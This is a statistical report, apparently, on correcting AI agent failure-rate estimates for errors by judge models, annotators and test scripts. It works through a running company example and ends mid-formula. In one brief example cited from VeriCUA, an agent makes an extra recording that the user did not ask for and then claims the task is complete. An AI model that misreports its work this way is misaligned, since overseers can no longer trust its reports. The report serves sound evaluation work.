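# Measurement error in AI failure labels: estimating the true failure rate from imperfect adjudication

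## Failures, labels and adjudicators

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that it fails when given a task. Developers and auditors estimate it by running the system many times and counting the failures. A person or a program has to decide whether each run failed, and some of those decisions are wrong. Statisticians call these mistakes measurement error or misclassification. Much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from medicine, which has long had the same problem. A screening test misses some people who are ill and flags some who are healthy, so the share of positive tests is not the same as the share of people who are ill.

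Suppose a company wants to know how often its AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by operating software, fails at office errands such as ordering supplies or changing a booking. The company picks 2,000 tasks at random from a large pool and has the agent attempt each once. Each attempt is a run, and each run leaves a transcript of what the agent saw and did. Nobody has time to read 2,000 transcripts, so a judge model (a second language model with instructions for grading) reads them and labels each run a failure or not. It labels 100 runs failures, and the company announces a failure rate of 5%.

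### Definition, true status and label

Interpreting the 5% requires distinguishing the definition of failure, the true status of each run under that definition, and the label that the judge model gave. The label can easily differ from the true status.

What counts as a failure depends on the definition an evaluator chooses. Suppose an agent finds the right product but a login wall stops it from adding the product to the cart. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, score such a run twice. The agent gets full credit for how it worked, but the run counts as a failure because the user did not get what they asked for. Scoring the outcome also requires judgment. They assume that a reasonable user would forgive rounding $5.95 to $6 but not the purchase of a warranty nobody ordered. They also accept a table booked through a different site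 from the one the user named, unless the user insisted on that site. A stricter evaluator could count that booking as a failure and get a higher failure rate, without either evaluator having made an error. This is a good reason to follow the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to write down a precise, operational definition of what they are measuring before they run anything.

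Once failure is defined, each run either is or is not a failure, whether or not anyone finds out. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this with two variables for each response, the true status and the judge's label, each equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The prompt and response fully determine the true status, but the label is partly random, since a judge model may grade the same response differently a second time. The true failure rate, θ, is the probability that the true status is 1. The label rate, p, is the probability that the label is 1, and it is what the company has estimated.

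A bad definition of success can be mistaken for labelling error. In the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers, some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and decline. A script compares the final state of the database with the correct state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks. Those labels are correct if success means that the database ends up in the right state, but that is a poor definition. If success means that the agent understood the request and declined it, the script has passed many failures. Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to the task rather than the check. Statistical methods for handling labelling error apply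 only under the second definition, which is sensible but which the labels fail to match.

### People, judge models and test scripts

An adjudicator is whoever or whatever labels a run: a person, a judge model, a test script, or some combination of them.

People overlook things in long records. A failure may be visible in only one screenshot, halfway through a run of a hundred steps. Rosset and colleagues cite AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels, where human annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. When two annotators disagree about a run and the definition settles the case, one of them is wrong. The agreement rate does not measure how often both missed the same failure.

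Judge models tend to accept the agent's own account of what it did. *VeriCUA* (2026), which describes a verifier that inspects the machine after a run, gives an example. A user asked for one video, and the agent recorded three clips and claimed that the task was complete. Two ordinary judge models passed the run without checking the device's media store, which held the extra clips. A judge that sees only the surface of a run can also fail a successful one. In another case from *VeriCUA*, the agent queued tracks in exactly the order requested, but only the app's playback database showed this, and both judges failed the run. Missed failures can be very common. Rosset and colleagues report that WebVoyager, an older judge that works from screenshots and the agent's final answer, passed at least 45% of the runs that human annotators had failed. For WebJudge, which ignores the final answer and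 picks out the relevant screenshots, the figure was at least 22%.

Test scripts apply a fixed rule, which may not cover enough cases. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, counts a repair as successful if the repaired program passes a suite of unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of behaviour). A wrong repair passes if the tests leave out the case it gets wrong. Zhu and colleagues give an example from a benchmark of numerical code. The function ReLU returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so a test that uses only negative numbers would also pass a program that always returns zero. Scripts can also fail correct work. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites the Chrome tasks of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, where broken selectors in the checking code led to a 28% underestimate of performance. Running a script again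 does not expose such errors, because the script returns the same wrong label every time and there is no second rater to disagree with it.

### The binomial model and its interval

Write 1 for each run that the judge model labels a failure and 0 for each run that it does not. The binomial model assumes that every run has the same probability p of getting a 1, and that the runs are independent, so that knowing the label of one is no help in guessing the label of another. If X is the number of 1s among n runs, then

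P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

The company picked its tasks at random, so before the draw every run had the same probability of ending with a failure label, equal to the average over the whole pool. This makes a common probability more plausible, even though some tasks are harder than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise treats benchmark questions as draws from a larger, unseen population.

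Independence is easier to violate. If the company had run each of 200 tasks ten times, the ten labels for one task would tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, where all ten labels for each task are the same, 2,000 runs give only as much information as 200. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which add the correlation within each group of related questions to the usual formula. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the naive one.

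The natural estimate of p is the observed share, p̂ = X/n, here 100/2,000 or 5%. A different draw of 2,000 tasks would have given a somewhat different share, and the standard error measures how much such shares typically vary:

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/2,000) ≈ 0.49 percentage points.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 4.0% to 6.0%. The 95% means that if the company repeated the exercise many times, with 2,000 fresh tasks each time, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain p.

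The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is fine for thousands of runs but poor for a few dozen. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a sample has no failures, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, even though the true rate could be higher. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. The Wilson interval for the company's data runs from 4.1% to 6.0%, so the choice hardly matters here.

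The choice of population matters more. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards institute released in February 2026, distinguishes performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The interval above is for the wider universe. It would be too wide for a claim about only these 2,000 tasks, because it includes the uncertainty from sampling them.

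The interval covers chance in which runs the company got and in how the judge model graded them. It does not cover labelling error, because the calculation treats every label, 1 or 0, as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing methods for error bars, including Miller's, for assuming that the evaluator's labels are true. More runs do not fix this. With 200,000 runs and the same 5% share, the interval for p would narrow to between 4.9% and 5.1%, but it would still leave out labelling error.

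### The two-by-two table

Now suppose that experts establish the true status of all 2,000 runs. No company would pay for this review, which is why this one used a judge model, but the results would show what the 100 labels consist of.

| | Labelled a failure | Not labelled a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 42 | 10 | 52 |
| Non-failure | 58 | 1,890 | 1,948 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

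The agent actually failed 52 times, a rate of 2.6%. That rate is well outside the interval because the 58 false alarms far outnumber the 10 misses. From the labels alone, the company knows only the bottom row of the table.

Sensitivity, s, is the probability that a real failure gets the failure label. Here it is 42/52, about 81%. The false-positive rate, f, is the probability that a non-failure gets that label, here 58/1,948 or about 3.0%. Specificity is 1 − f, about 97.0%. Precision is the share of runs labelled failures that are real failures, here 42/100 or 42%. More than half of the judge model's failure labels are wrong, even though it flags only about 3% of non-failures, because non-failures far outnumber real failures (1,948 to 52).

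For the same reason, an adjudicator's precision varies with the agent's true failure rate. If this judge model assessed a worse agent, one that fails in 400 of 2,000 runs, and s and f stayed the same, it would label about 323 of the 400 failures and about 48 of the 1,600 non-failures as failures. Its precision would rise to 87%.

Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, misleads in another way. The judge model labels 1,932 of the 2,000 runs correctly, or 96.6%, but a program that never labels a run as a failure would score higher, at 97.4%.

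Youden's J avoids both problems. It is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate,

J = s − f ≈ 0.81 − 0.03 = 0.78,

and it measures the adjudicator's power to tell failures from non-failures. W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 for diagnostic tests. A perfect adjudicator has a J of 1. The program that never labels a failure has a J of 0, and so does any adjudicator that labels failures and non-failures at the same rate, in which case, as Feng and colleagues note, the label carries no information about the true status. A negative J means that the labels point the wrong way and would do better reversed.

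The choice of measure can change which judge looks best. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two judges on 1,000 cases, 83 of which were real safety violations. The first judge caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second has higher accuracy (90% versus 85%) and precision (41% versus 32%), but a lower J (0.49 versus 0.61). Collot and colleagues argue that J is the right criterion when the labels will be used to compare how often different models misbehave. Someone who has to read every flagged case by hand might reasonably care more about precision.

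Papers define "positive" differently, so anyone who takes these quantities from the literature has to check the definition first. In the table it means failure, as it does for Feng and colleagues. Lee and colleagues code a correct response as positive, so their sensitivity is the specificity given here, and their specificity is the sensitivity. Rosset and colleagues do the same, so their false positives are failures that the judge passed. WebVoyager's false-positive rate of at least 45% therefore corresponds to a sensitivity of at most 55% in the terms used here.

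### Checked cases and calibration

An evaluator estimates s and f from a limited number of checked cases. A checked case is a run whose true status someone has established independently of the adjudicator's label, usually by careful human review. That review can also be wrong. The checked cases used to measure an adjudicator's errors are its calibration set; Collot and colleagues call theirs a golden set. The estimate of s is the share of real failures in the set that the adjudicator labelled as failures, and the estimate of f is the share of non-failures that it labelled as failures.

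Calibrating an adjudicator means measuring its error rates on checked cases. Machine-learning researchers often use "calibrate" differently, to mean adjusting a model's stated probabilities until they match frequencies, so that 70% of the runs given a 70% chance of failure do fail. An adjudicator that returns only "failure" or "not a failure" states no probabilities, but its error rates can still be measured.

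*ANCHOR* (2026), which describes a method for generating training data for computer-using agents, includes a small check of this sort. Its verifier, a language model, labelled each run by whether it had completed its task. Annotators then judged 100 randomly chosen runs without seeing the verifier's labels, and agreed with it on 87. This gives a 95% interval of 79.0% to 92.2% under the same binomial model, applied to agreement instead of failure. Blinding matters because annotators who have seen a label may drift towards it. But the agreement rate does not show how the 13 disagreements divide between missed failures and false alarms, and s and f depend on that division. Estimating s and f also requires enough real failures and real successes. If the company checked 200 of its 2,000 runs at random, it could expect about five real failures among them, and would have to estimate s from those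 five alone.

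## What a binomial model fitted to labels estimates

The company's 5% estimates the label rate. How far it is from the agent's true failure rate depends on how often the agent fails and how often the judge model makes each kind of mistake.

### From the failure rate to the label rate

A run can get a failure label because it failed and the judge model caught it, or because it did not fail and the judge model flagged it anyway. Real failures make up a share θ of all runs, and the judge model catches a share s of them, so correct failure labels account for sθ of all runs. Non-failures make up 1 − θ, and the judge model flags a share f of those, so false alarms account for f(1 − θ). No run belongs to both groups, so the two shares add up to the label rate:

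p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ = f + Jθ.

This equation follows from the law of total probability. Lee and colleagues derive the same equation with correct responses coded as positive. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) call it the classical misclassification relationship in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

Round the company's error rates to s = 0.80 and f = 0.03, so that J = 0.77. With a true failure rate of 2.6%,

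p = 0.80 × 0.026 + 0.03 × 0.974 = 0.0208 + 0.0292 = 0.050.

Out of every 1,000 runs, about 21 get a failure label they deserve and about 29 get one they don't.

The label rate rises linearly with θ, from f (3%) for an agent that never fails to s (80%) for an agent that always fails. Each extra percentage point of real failure therefore adds 0.77 percentage points to the label rate.

However inaccurate the judge model is, the observed share of failure labels is an unbiased estimate of p, the probability that a run is labelled a failure. If the runs are independent, the usual binomial interval is also valid for p. But p is not the true failure rate θ, as Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

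Collecting more runs therefore makes the company more certain about the wrong quantity. Going from 2,000 runs to 200,000 narrows the interval around 5%, but the gap of 2.4 points stays constant. The estimate's root-mean-square error, which combines this gap with random variation, falls only from 2.45 to 2.40 points.

With more data, the usual 95% interval narrows and misses 2.6% more often. With 100 runs, it would contain 2.6% about 87% of the time, but with 2,000 runs it would do so less than 0.1% of the time. Gaba and Winkler found the same problem in *Implications of Errors in Survey Data* (1992), which reanalysed surveys that asked people to recall their purchases. Ignoring the errors in people's answers often gave estimates that were too high and intervals that were unrealistically narrow.

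### Where the errors cancel

Subtracting θ from p gives the bias:

p − θ = f(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ.

The bias is the share of runs that are false alarms minus the share that are missed failures. It is zero when the two are equal, which happens at

θ* = f/(f + 1 − s).

For the company's judge model this is 0.03/0.23, or about 13%. If the agent really failed in 13% of 2,000 runs, the judge model would miss about 52 of the 261 failures and flag about 52 of the 1,739 non-failures, so the label rate would be right even though more than a hundred labels were wrong. The labels overstate the failure rate when the true rate is below 13%, because there are so many non-failures that mistaken flags outnumber missed failures, and understate it when the true rate is above 13%.

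| True failure rate | Label rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | +3.0 |
| 1% | 3.8% | +2.8 |
| 2.6% | 5.0% | +2.4 |
| 10% | 10.7% | +0.7 |
| 13% | 13.0% | 0.0 |
| 20% | 18.4% | −1.6 |
| 40% | 33.8% | −6.2 |

The bias can also be written as (f + 1 − s)(θ* − θ), the form Lee and colleagues use to show its direction. The sum of the two error rates, f + 1 − s, scales the bias, and the ratio of the false-alarm rate to the miss rate sets the cancelling point, θ*. Halving both error rates would halve the judge model's bias at every failure rate but leave its cancelling point at 13%. In Lee and colleagues' example, a judge misses 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, so its errors cancel when a quarter of the responses are incorrect.

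When failures are rare, the bias is close to the false-positive rate f, so even a modest f can make the bias larger than the true failure rate. Evans, Guttman and colleagues (1996), in *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification*, use the example of a made-up disease that affects 12% of patients. Doctors miss it in 5% of the patients who have it and diagnose it in 20% of those who don't, so they diagnose it in 29% of all patients, more than twice the true share.

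A judge that makes only one kind of error biases the estimated failure rate in a known direction. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) checked a judge model against existing human grades on 292 proposed fixes for merge conflicts, which arise when two programmers edit the same code in incompatible ways. The judge rejected all 111 bad fixes and 64 of the 181 acceptable ones, so in this report's terms its sensitivity was 100% and its false-positive rate was 35%. The failure rate on that set was 60% by the judge's labels and 38% by the human grades. The paper concludes that every success rate from this judge is a conservative lower bound.

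That follows only if the judge keeps catching nearly all the bad fixes. When a version of the judge graded 20 cases from a separate blind sample, it accepted two of the four bad fixes. Four cases are far too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity, but the two misses are a reason not to treat the bound as guaranteed.

### Why labels alone cannot separate θ, s and f

If the company knew s and f, it could solve the equation for θ. But it cannot estimate all three from the labels, no matter how many it has.

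The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability they give to the data actually observed. For X failure labels in n runs, it is

L(θ, s, f) = C(n, X) · (f + Jθ)^X · (1 − f − Jθ)^(n − X).

The three unknowns appear only in the combination f + Jθ, which is p. Any two sets of values with the same p therefore give the same probability to every possible count, and no count can favour one over the other. Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable. All of the following give a label rate of 5%:

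| θ | s | f | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.05 | The agent never fails and every failure label is a false alarm |
| 2.6% | 0.80 | 0.03 | The company's actual situation |
| 5% | 1 | 0 | The judge model is perfect |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0 | The judge model misses half of all failures |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.01 | The judge model misses almost everything |
| 97.4% | 0.03 | 0.80 | The labels point the wrong way |

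In each row, the company's result of exactly 100 failure labels in 2,000 runs has a probability of about 4%. The usual analysis picks the third row by assuming that s = 1 and f = 0.

Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, draw the values of θ, s and f that fit the labels equally well as a surface in three dimensions. For a fixed θ, the pairs of s and f that give the observed label rate lie on a straight line. The line turns as θ changes, so the surface looks like a twisted sheet. With a label rate of 5%, the line is f = 0.05 when the agent never fails, s + f = 0.10 when it fails half the time, and s = 0.05 when it always fails. More labels make the estimate of p more precise and so make the sheet thinner, but they do not show where on it the true values are.

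Assuming that J is positive helps a little. Every point on the sheet has a mirror image in which failures and non-failures are swapped, and the second and last rows of the table are one such pair. Evans and colleagues rule out the mirror images by requiring the label rate to rise with the true rate, which is the same as requiring J > 0. This assumption is reasonable for most adjudicators, but it removes only the last row of the table and still leaves true rates from 0% to 50%.

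The same limit shows up in the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply data distinguish neighbouring parameter values. Chen and colleagues write it out for labels without any checked cases. In the notation used here, each label contributes

g gᵀ / (p(1 − p)), where g = (J, θ, 1 − θ).

The entries of g are the rates at which p changes with θ, s and f. A matrix built from a single vector in this way has rank one, so it carries information in only one direction. Estimating three unknowns requires a matrix of rank three. Collecting a hundred times as many labels would multiply every entry of the matrix by a hundred, but its rank would still be one.

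A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. If the company puts a prior only on θ and treats the labels as correct, enough data will bring the estimate to 5% under any reasonable prior.

Suppose instead that the company doesn't know s and f, and treats all pairs with s > f as equally probable. Suppose also that it has unlimited labels, so it knows that p is exactly 5%. The updated distribution for θ is then proportional to the prior multiplied by (1 − p)/(1 − θ) for values of θ below p, and by p/θ for values above it. With a flat prior on θ, the median is about 14%, and the central 95% of the distribution runs from 0.5% to 91%. With a prior confined to values below 5%, the multiplier varies by only about 5% over the whole range, so the updated distribution is almost the same as the prior, even with unlimited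 labels.

Statisticians have disagreed about how much non-identifiability matters in a Bayesian analysis. Evans and colleagues wrote that it was no obstacle, since one can integrate over the unknown error rates. Two of them, Haitovsky and Swartz, also co-wrote the 2004 paper, which quotes Dennis Lindley's remark that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach" and disagrees. It calls it nonsensical to use a prior that is flat across values the data cannot distinguish. For a single set of labels, the later paper makes the stronger argument. Integrating always gives an answer, but with flat priors the answer above is a range from 0.5% to 91%, and its shape comes from an assumption about s and f that nobody at the company believes.

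The problem is much older than judge models. Irwin Bross set out the standard framework in 1954, in a paper on two-way tables of patients. The usual significance tests for such tables assume that every patient is in the right cell, and he asked how misclassified patients affect the tests' conclusions. He noted that there is almost no risk of error in recording whether a patient lived or died, but a considerable risk in complex diagnoses. A large mental-health survey that relies on a questionnaire because psychiatrists cannot examine everybody could easily misclassify people in both directions. According to Swartz and colleagues, Bross showed that ignoring misclassification can bias estimates profoundly, even though binomial data contain no information about the misclassification probabilities. Evans and colleagues add that he showed both error rates are needed to correct the bias.

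In 1970 Tenenbein treated this as a budget problem. An investigator wants to estimate a proportion as precisely as the money allows, and can use a cheap classification method that sometimes errs or an expensive one that does not. Using only the expensive method leaves too small a sample, while using only the cheap one leaves the estimate biased. Tenenbein proposed applying both methods to part of the sample to measure how often the cheap one is wrong. Evaluators face the same problem when they pay experts to read some of the transcripts that a judge model has labelled.

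### Four objections

The case against reporting the share of failure labels as a failure rate has five premises:

1. Under the chosen definition, each run either is or is not a failure, and θ is the probability that it is.
2. The adjudicator misses some failures, or flags some non-failures, or both.
3. A binomial model fitted to the labels estimates p.
4. p equals θ only if false alarms and missed failures are equally common.
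5. The labels alone do not show whether they are equally common.

The share of failure labels therefore estimates the true failure rate only when combined with outside information about the adjudicator's errors. The last three premises are mathematical results if the runs are independent and all have the same probability of being labeled a failure. Someone could reject the second premise for a script that compares multiple-choice answers with a correct key, but not for a judge model that reads transcripts. Most objections come from people who accept all five premises but think that the errors are too small to matter, or that they affect only a number nobody needs.

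#### The adjudicator agrees with people

Evaluators often defend a judge model by showing that it agrees with human annotators. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, compared two judge models with three people on 80 examples. Judges and people gave exactly the same score on a five-point severity scale 84.7% of the time for reasoning traces and 86.7% for final responses. For reasoning traces, the people agreed with each other 80.9% of the time. The paper presents these results as support for using the judges as a proxy for human annotation.

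High agreement limits the bias in the label rate. The disagreement rate is the share of false alarms plus the share of missed failures, and the bias is the difference between those two shares, so the bias can't be larger than the disagreement rate. The company's judge model disagrees with the experts on 3.4% of runs, so its label rate is within 3.4 points of the true rate. An error of that size might be tolerable for an agent that fails 40% of the time, but for one that fails 2.6% of the time, the label rate could be more than double the true rate, and in this case it is nearly double. A high agreement rate is therefore reassuring only if the disagreement rate is small compared with the failure rate. The agreement rate also has to be measured on runs like the ones being evaluated, because a sample balanced across types of failure, such as the one in *Chain of Risk*, can have a quite different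 mix of failures and non-failures.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the system under test is usually right, a judge with high agreement can be only slightly more accurate than one that accepts every answer. Eight models judged each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted all its answers would have been right about 81% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84% as a judge of GPT-5.5.

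Choi and colleagues asked whether measuring the judge's errors and correcting for them would take fewer human labels than ignoring the judge and checking a random sample of answers. For this pair, it would take about four times as many. Correction saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs, even under assumptions that favour the judge, such as no extra work to find enough wrong answers to check. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, had an accuracy of 89%, only five points higher than the pair with Claude Sonnet 5.

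#### The errors cancel out

For given s and f, the judge model's false alarms and misses balance at only one true failure rate, here 13%. There is no reason to expect an agent to fail at that rate.

The objection is partly right for agents near the cancelling point. With the company's error rates, the label rate is within one percentage point of the truth for any θ between about 8.7% and 17.4%. An evaluator could adjust the judge model's instructions until false alarms and misses were equally common on a set of checked cases, but they would stay balanced only for agents that fail about as often as the one in those cases. When the developers improve the agent, there are fewer real failures to miss and slightly more non-failures to flag. If the true failure rate fell from 13% to 2.6%, the label rate would fall only from 13% to 5%, so labels that gave the correct rate before the improvement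 would understate it.

#### Only rankings or trends matter

Often nobody needs the exact failure rate. The company may only want to know whether this month's agent is better than last month's. If s and f are the same for both versions, the false-positive rate drops out when one label rate is subtracted from the other:

p₁ − p₂ = J(θ₁ − θ₂).

Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968), in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, give this formula for comparing disease rates in two populations and credit it to earlier work by Rubin and co-workers. They found some comfort in it. As long as J is positive, the group with the higher true rate also has the higher apparent rate, and misclassification never makes the difference look larger than it is. (Sampling variation still can.)

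This defence of rankings is sound under those conditions, but the labels still understate the difference between versions. Suppose last month's agent failed 5.2% of the time and this month's fails 2.6% of the time, with label rates of 7.0% and 5.0%. The order is right, but the difference has shrunk from 2.6 points to 2.0, and a halving of failures looks like a cut of less than a third. The smaller difference is also harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 870 runs of each version with perfect labels and about 2,200 with the labels it has.

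The defence depends on s and f staying constant. In *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology*, Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues (1980) warn that if s and f change even slightly as the rate changes, the power to detect a trend can be dramatically affected. Fiedler finds that a comparison can rank models in the wrong order when a judge's error rates differ between them.

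#### The label rate is what we want

Sometimes the flag rate itself is the quantity of interest. Suppose the company deploys the agent and sends every flagged run to a human reviewer. If about 5% of 10,000 daily runs are flagged, the company needs enough reviewers to read about 500 transcripts a day, even if most of the flags are false alarms. The flag rate also matters when a system stops the agent every time the judge model flags a run, and the company wants to know how often customers will be interrupted. In both cases, the binomial estimate and its interval can be used without correction.

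An evaluator can also define failure so that the label rate is the right quantity. If a contract defines a successful software repair as one that passes a named test suite, the suite's labels are correct by definition, and p and θ are the same. This is legitimate, but the evaluator can then no longer claim to have measured whether the repaired program works, which is what most readers care about. The company could likewise describe its 5% as the rate at which a specific judge model, given specific instructions, labels runs as failures. That would be accurate, but replacing the judge model could change the figure even if the agent failed just as often as before.

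## Correcting the estimate with measured error rates

If the company measures how often its judge model makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the failure rate from the label rate. Measuring how often the judge model misses failures requires many real failures, and a random check of the current agent's runs would find only a handful. Suppose the company instead uses archived runs by earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. Experts read the transcripts, without seeing the judge model's labels, until they have found 100 failures and 400 non-failures. The judge model labels 80 of the failures and 12 of the non-failures as failures, so its estimated sensitivity is 80% and its estimated false-positive rate is 3%.

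### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The label rate is p = f + (s − f)θ. Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives

θ = (p − f)/(s − f) = (p − f)/J.

With the company's estimates, the corrected failure rate is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. Subtracting f removes the failure labels that the judge model would assign even if the agent never failed. We then divide by J because each percentage point of real failure raises the label rate by only 0.77 points.

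The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They called the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

The estimator assumes that s and f are the same in the calibration set and in the evaluation, and that labels depend only on whether the run actually failed. The judge model must therefore be equally likely to catch a failure in a long run or a short one, and in the archive or this month's 2,000 runs. Some failures can be harder to catch than others, provided that the average sensitivity is the same in both sets. The company's archive may not meet this condition. If older agents failed in cruder ways, their failures may be easier to spot, which would make the 80% sensitivity too high for the current agent.

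Lee and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that evaluators normally use the same judge and instructions for both sets, but concede that a response's length, style or type could affect a judge differently in different datasets. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues write in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity may be the largest barrier to using the method in epidemiology.

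The experts must also choose cases without regard to the judge model's labels. If they had looked for failures only among runs the judge had flagged, all 100 would have had a failure label, and the estimated sensitivity would have been 100%.

### A calibration set with a different failure rate

Failures make up 20% of the calibration set but only about 2.6% of the evaluation. This difference doesn't bias the correction, because the company estimates s from failures alone and f from non-failures alone. Adding another thousand non-failures to the calibration set would make the estimate of f more precise without biasing it.

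Precision does not carry over in this way. In the calibration set, 80 of the 92 runs with a failure label are real failures, a precision of 87%. In the evaluation it is about 42%. Suppose the company assumed that 87% of its failure labels were right, and that 20 in 408 of its other labels hid a failure, as in the calibration set. It would estimate a failure rate of

0.05 × 0.87 + 0.95 × 0.049 ≈ 9.0%,

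more than three times the true rate.

Lee and colleagues simulated this situation. They fixed the judge's error rates, kept the share of correct responses in the evaluation at 50%, and varied the share in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed unbiased throughout. Estimators that carry over the judge's precision from the calibration set were biased whenever the two shares differed, and so was prediction-powered inference, which carries over the average labelling error. Drawing the calibration set at random from the evaluation runs removes this bias, but the company would then have only a handful of failures in the calibration set.

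### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, each with its own sampling error. The delta method approximates the combined effect by working out how far the result would move if each estimate were slightly off. An error of one percentage point in p moves the result by 1/J, or 1.3 points. The same error in f moves it by (1 − θ)/J, which is also about 1.3 points, but in s it moves the result by θ/J, only 0.03 points. Squaring these multipliers, applying them to the binomial variances and adding up gives

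Var(θ̂) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁]/J²,

where m₀ is the number of checked non-failures and m₁ the number of checked failures. The sum assumes that the calibration set and the evaluation are independent of each other.

| Source of uncertainty | Term | Value for the company | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label rate, from 2,000 runs | p(1 − p)/n | 0.0000238 | 25% |
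| False-positive rate, from 400 non-failures | (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ | 0.0000690 | 74% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 failures | θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ | 0.0000011 | 1% |

The terms add up to 0.0000938. Dividing by J² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.26 percentage points, so the simple 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 5.1%. This is two and a half times as wide as the company's interval of 4.0% to 6.0%, which treated the labels as correct.

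About three quarters of the corrected estimate's variance comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, f. Most of the 2,000 runs are non-failures, so a small error in f changes the expected number of false alarms considerably, while an error in s affects only the few runs that failed. The 12 mislabelled non-failures are the only evidence about how many false alarms to expect.

An evaluator who treated s and f as exactly known would drop the last two terms and report an interval of 1.4% to 3.8%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested intervals of this kind on almost a million simulated datasets. The intervals from all three methods that treat s and f as known contained the true rate much less often than the stated 95%. Rogan and Gladen's own interval, which allows for uncertainty in s and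 f but relies on a normal approximation, also contained it much less often than stated.

An interval that Lang and Reiczigel proposed in 2014 performed as it should in the same simulations, as did a Bayesian version of the correction. Lang and Reiczigel keep the variance formula but adjust what goes into it:

- They add about 1.9 failure labels and 1.9 other labels to the evaluation, so the company's label rate becomes 101.9/2,003.8, or 5.09%.
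- They add one correct and one wrong label to each half of the calibration set, so s becomes 81/102 and f becomes 13/402.
- They shift the centre of the interval slightly, here by 0.03 points, and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

These additions matter most when the counts are small. Without them, a judge that mislabelled none of 20 checked non-failures would seem to have a false-positive rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

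The company's adjusted interval runs from 0% to 5.0%, so the company can't rule out that its agent almost never fails. A judge model with a false-positive rate of 5% could plausibly mislabel only 12 of 400 non-failures, and it would label about 100 of 2,000 runs as failures even if none of them were.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with similar numbers. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false alarm among 32 uninfected women. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false alarm rate on only 32 women, so the result depends heavily on that one false alarm.

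### Which cases to check

When failures are rare, extra effort should go into checking non-failures. The table compares what the company could do next, assuming the estimated rates stay the same.

| Change | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | ± 2.47 |
| Label 198,000 more runs | ± 2.13 |
| Check 400 more failures | ± 2.45 |
| Check 400 more non-failures | ± 1.96 |

Checking 400 more non-failures, which are easy to find, would improve the estimate more than labelling 100 times as many runs. Failures are hard to find, and checking 400 more of them would barely improve the estimate.

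Lee and colleagues turn this into a rule for dividing a fixed budget. The evaluator first checks a small pilot set, for example ten failures and ten non-failures, to get rough values of s and f. The remaining checks then bring the calibration set as close as possible to the ratio

m₁/m₀ ≈ [p/(1 − p)] × √[(1 − s)/f],

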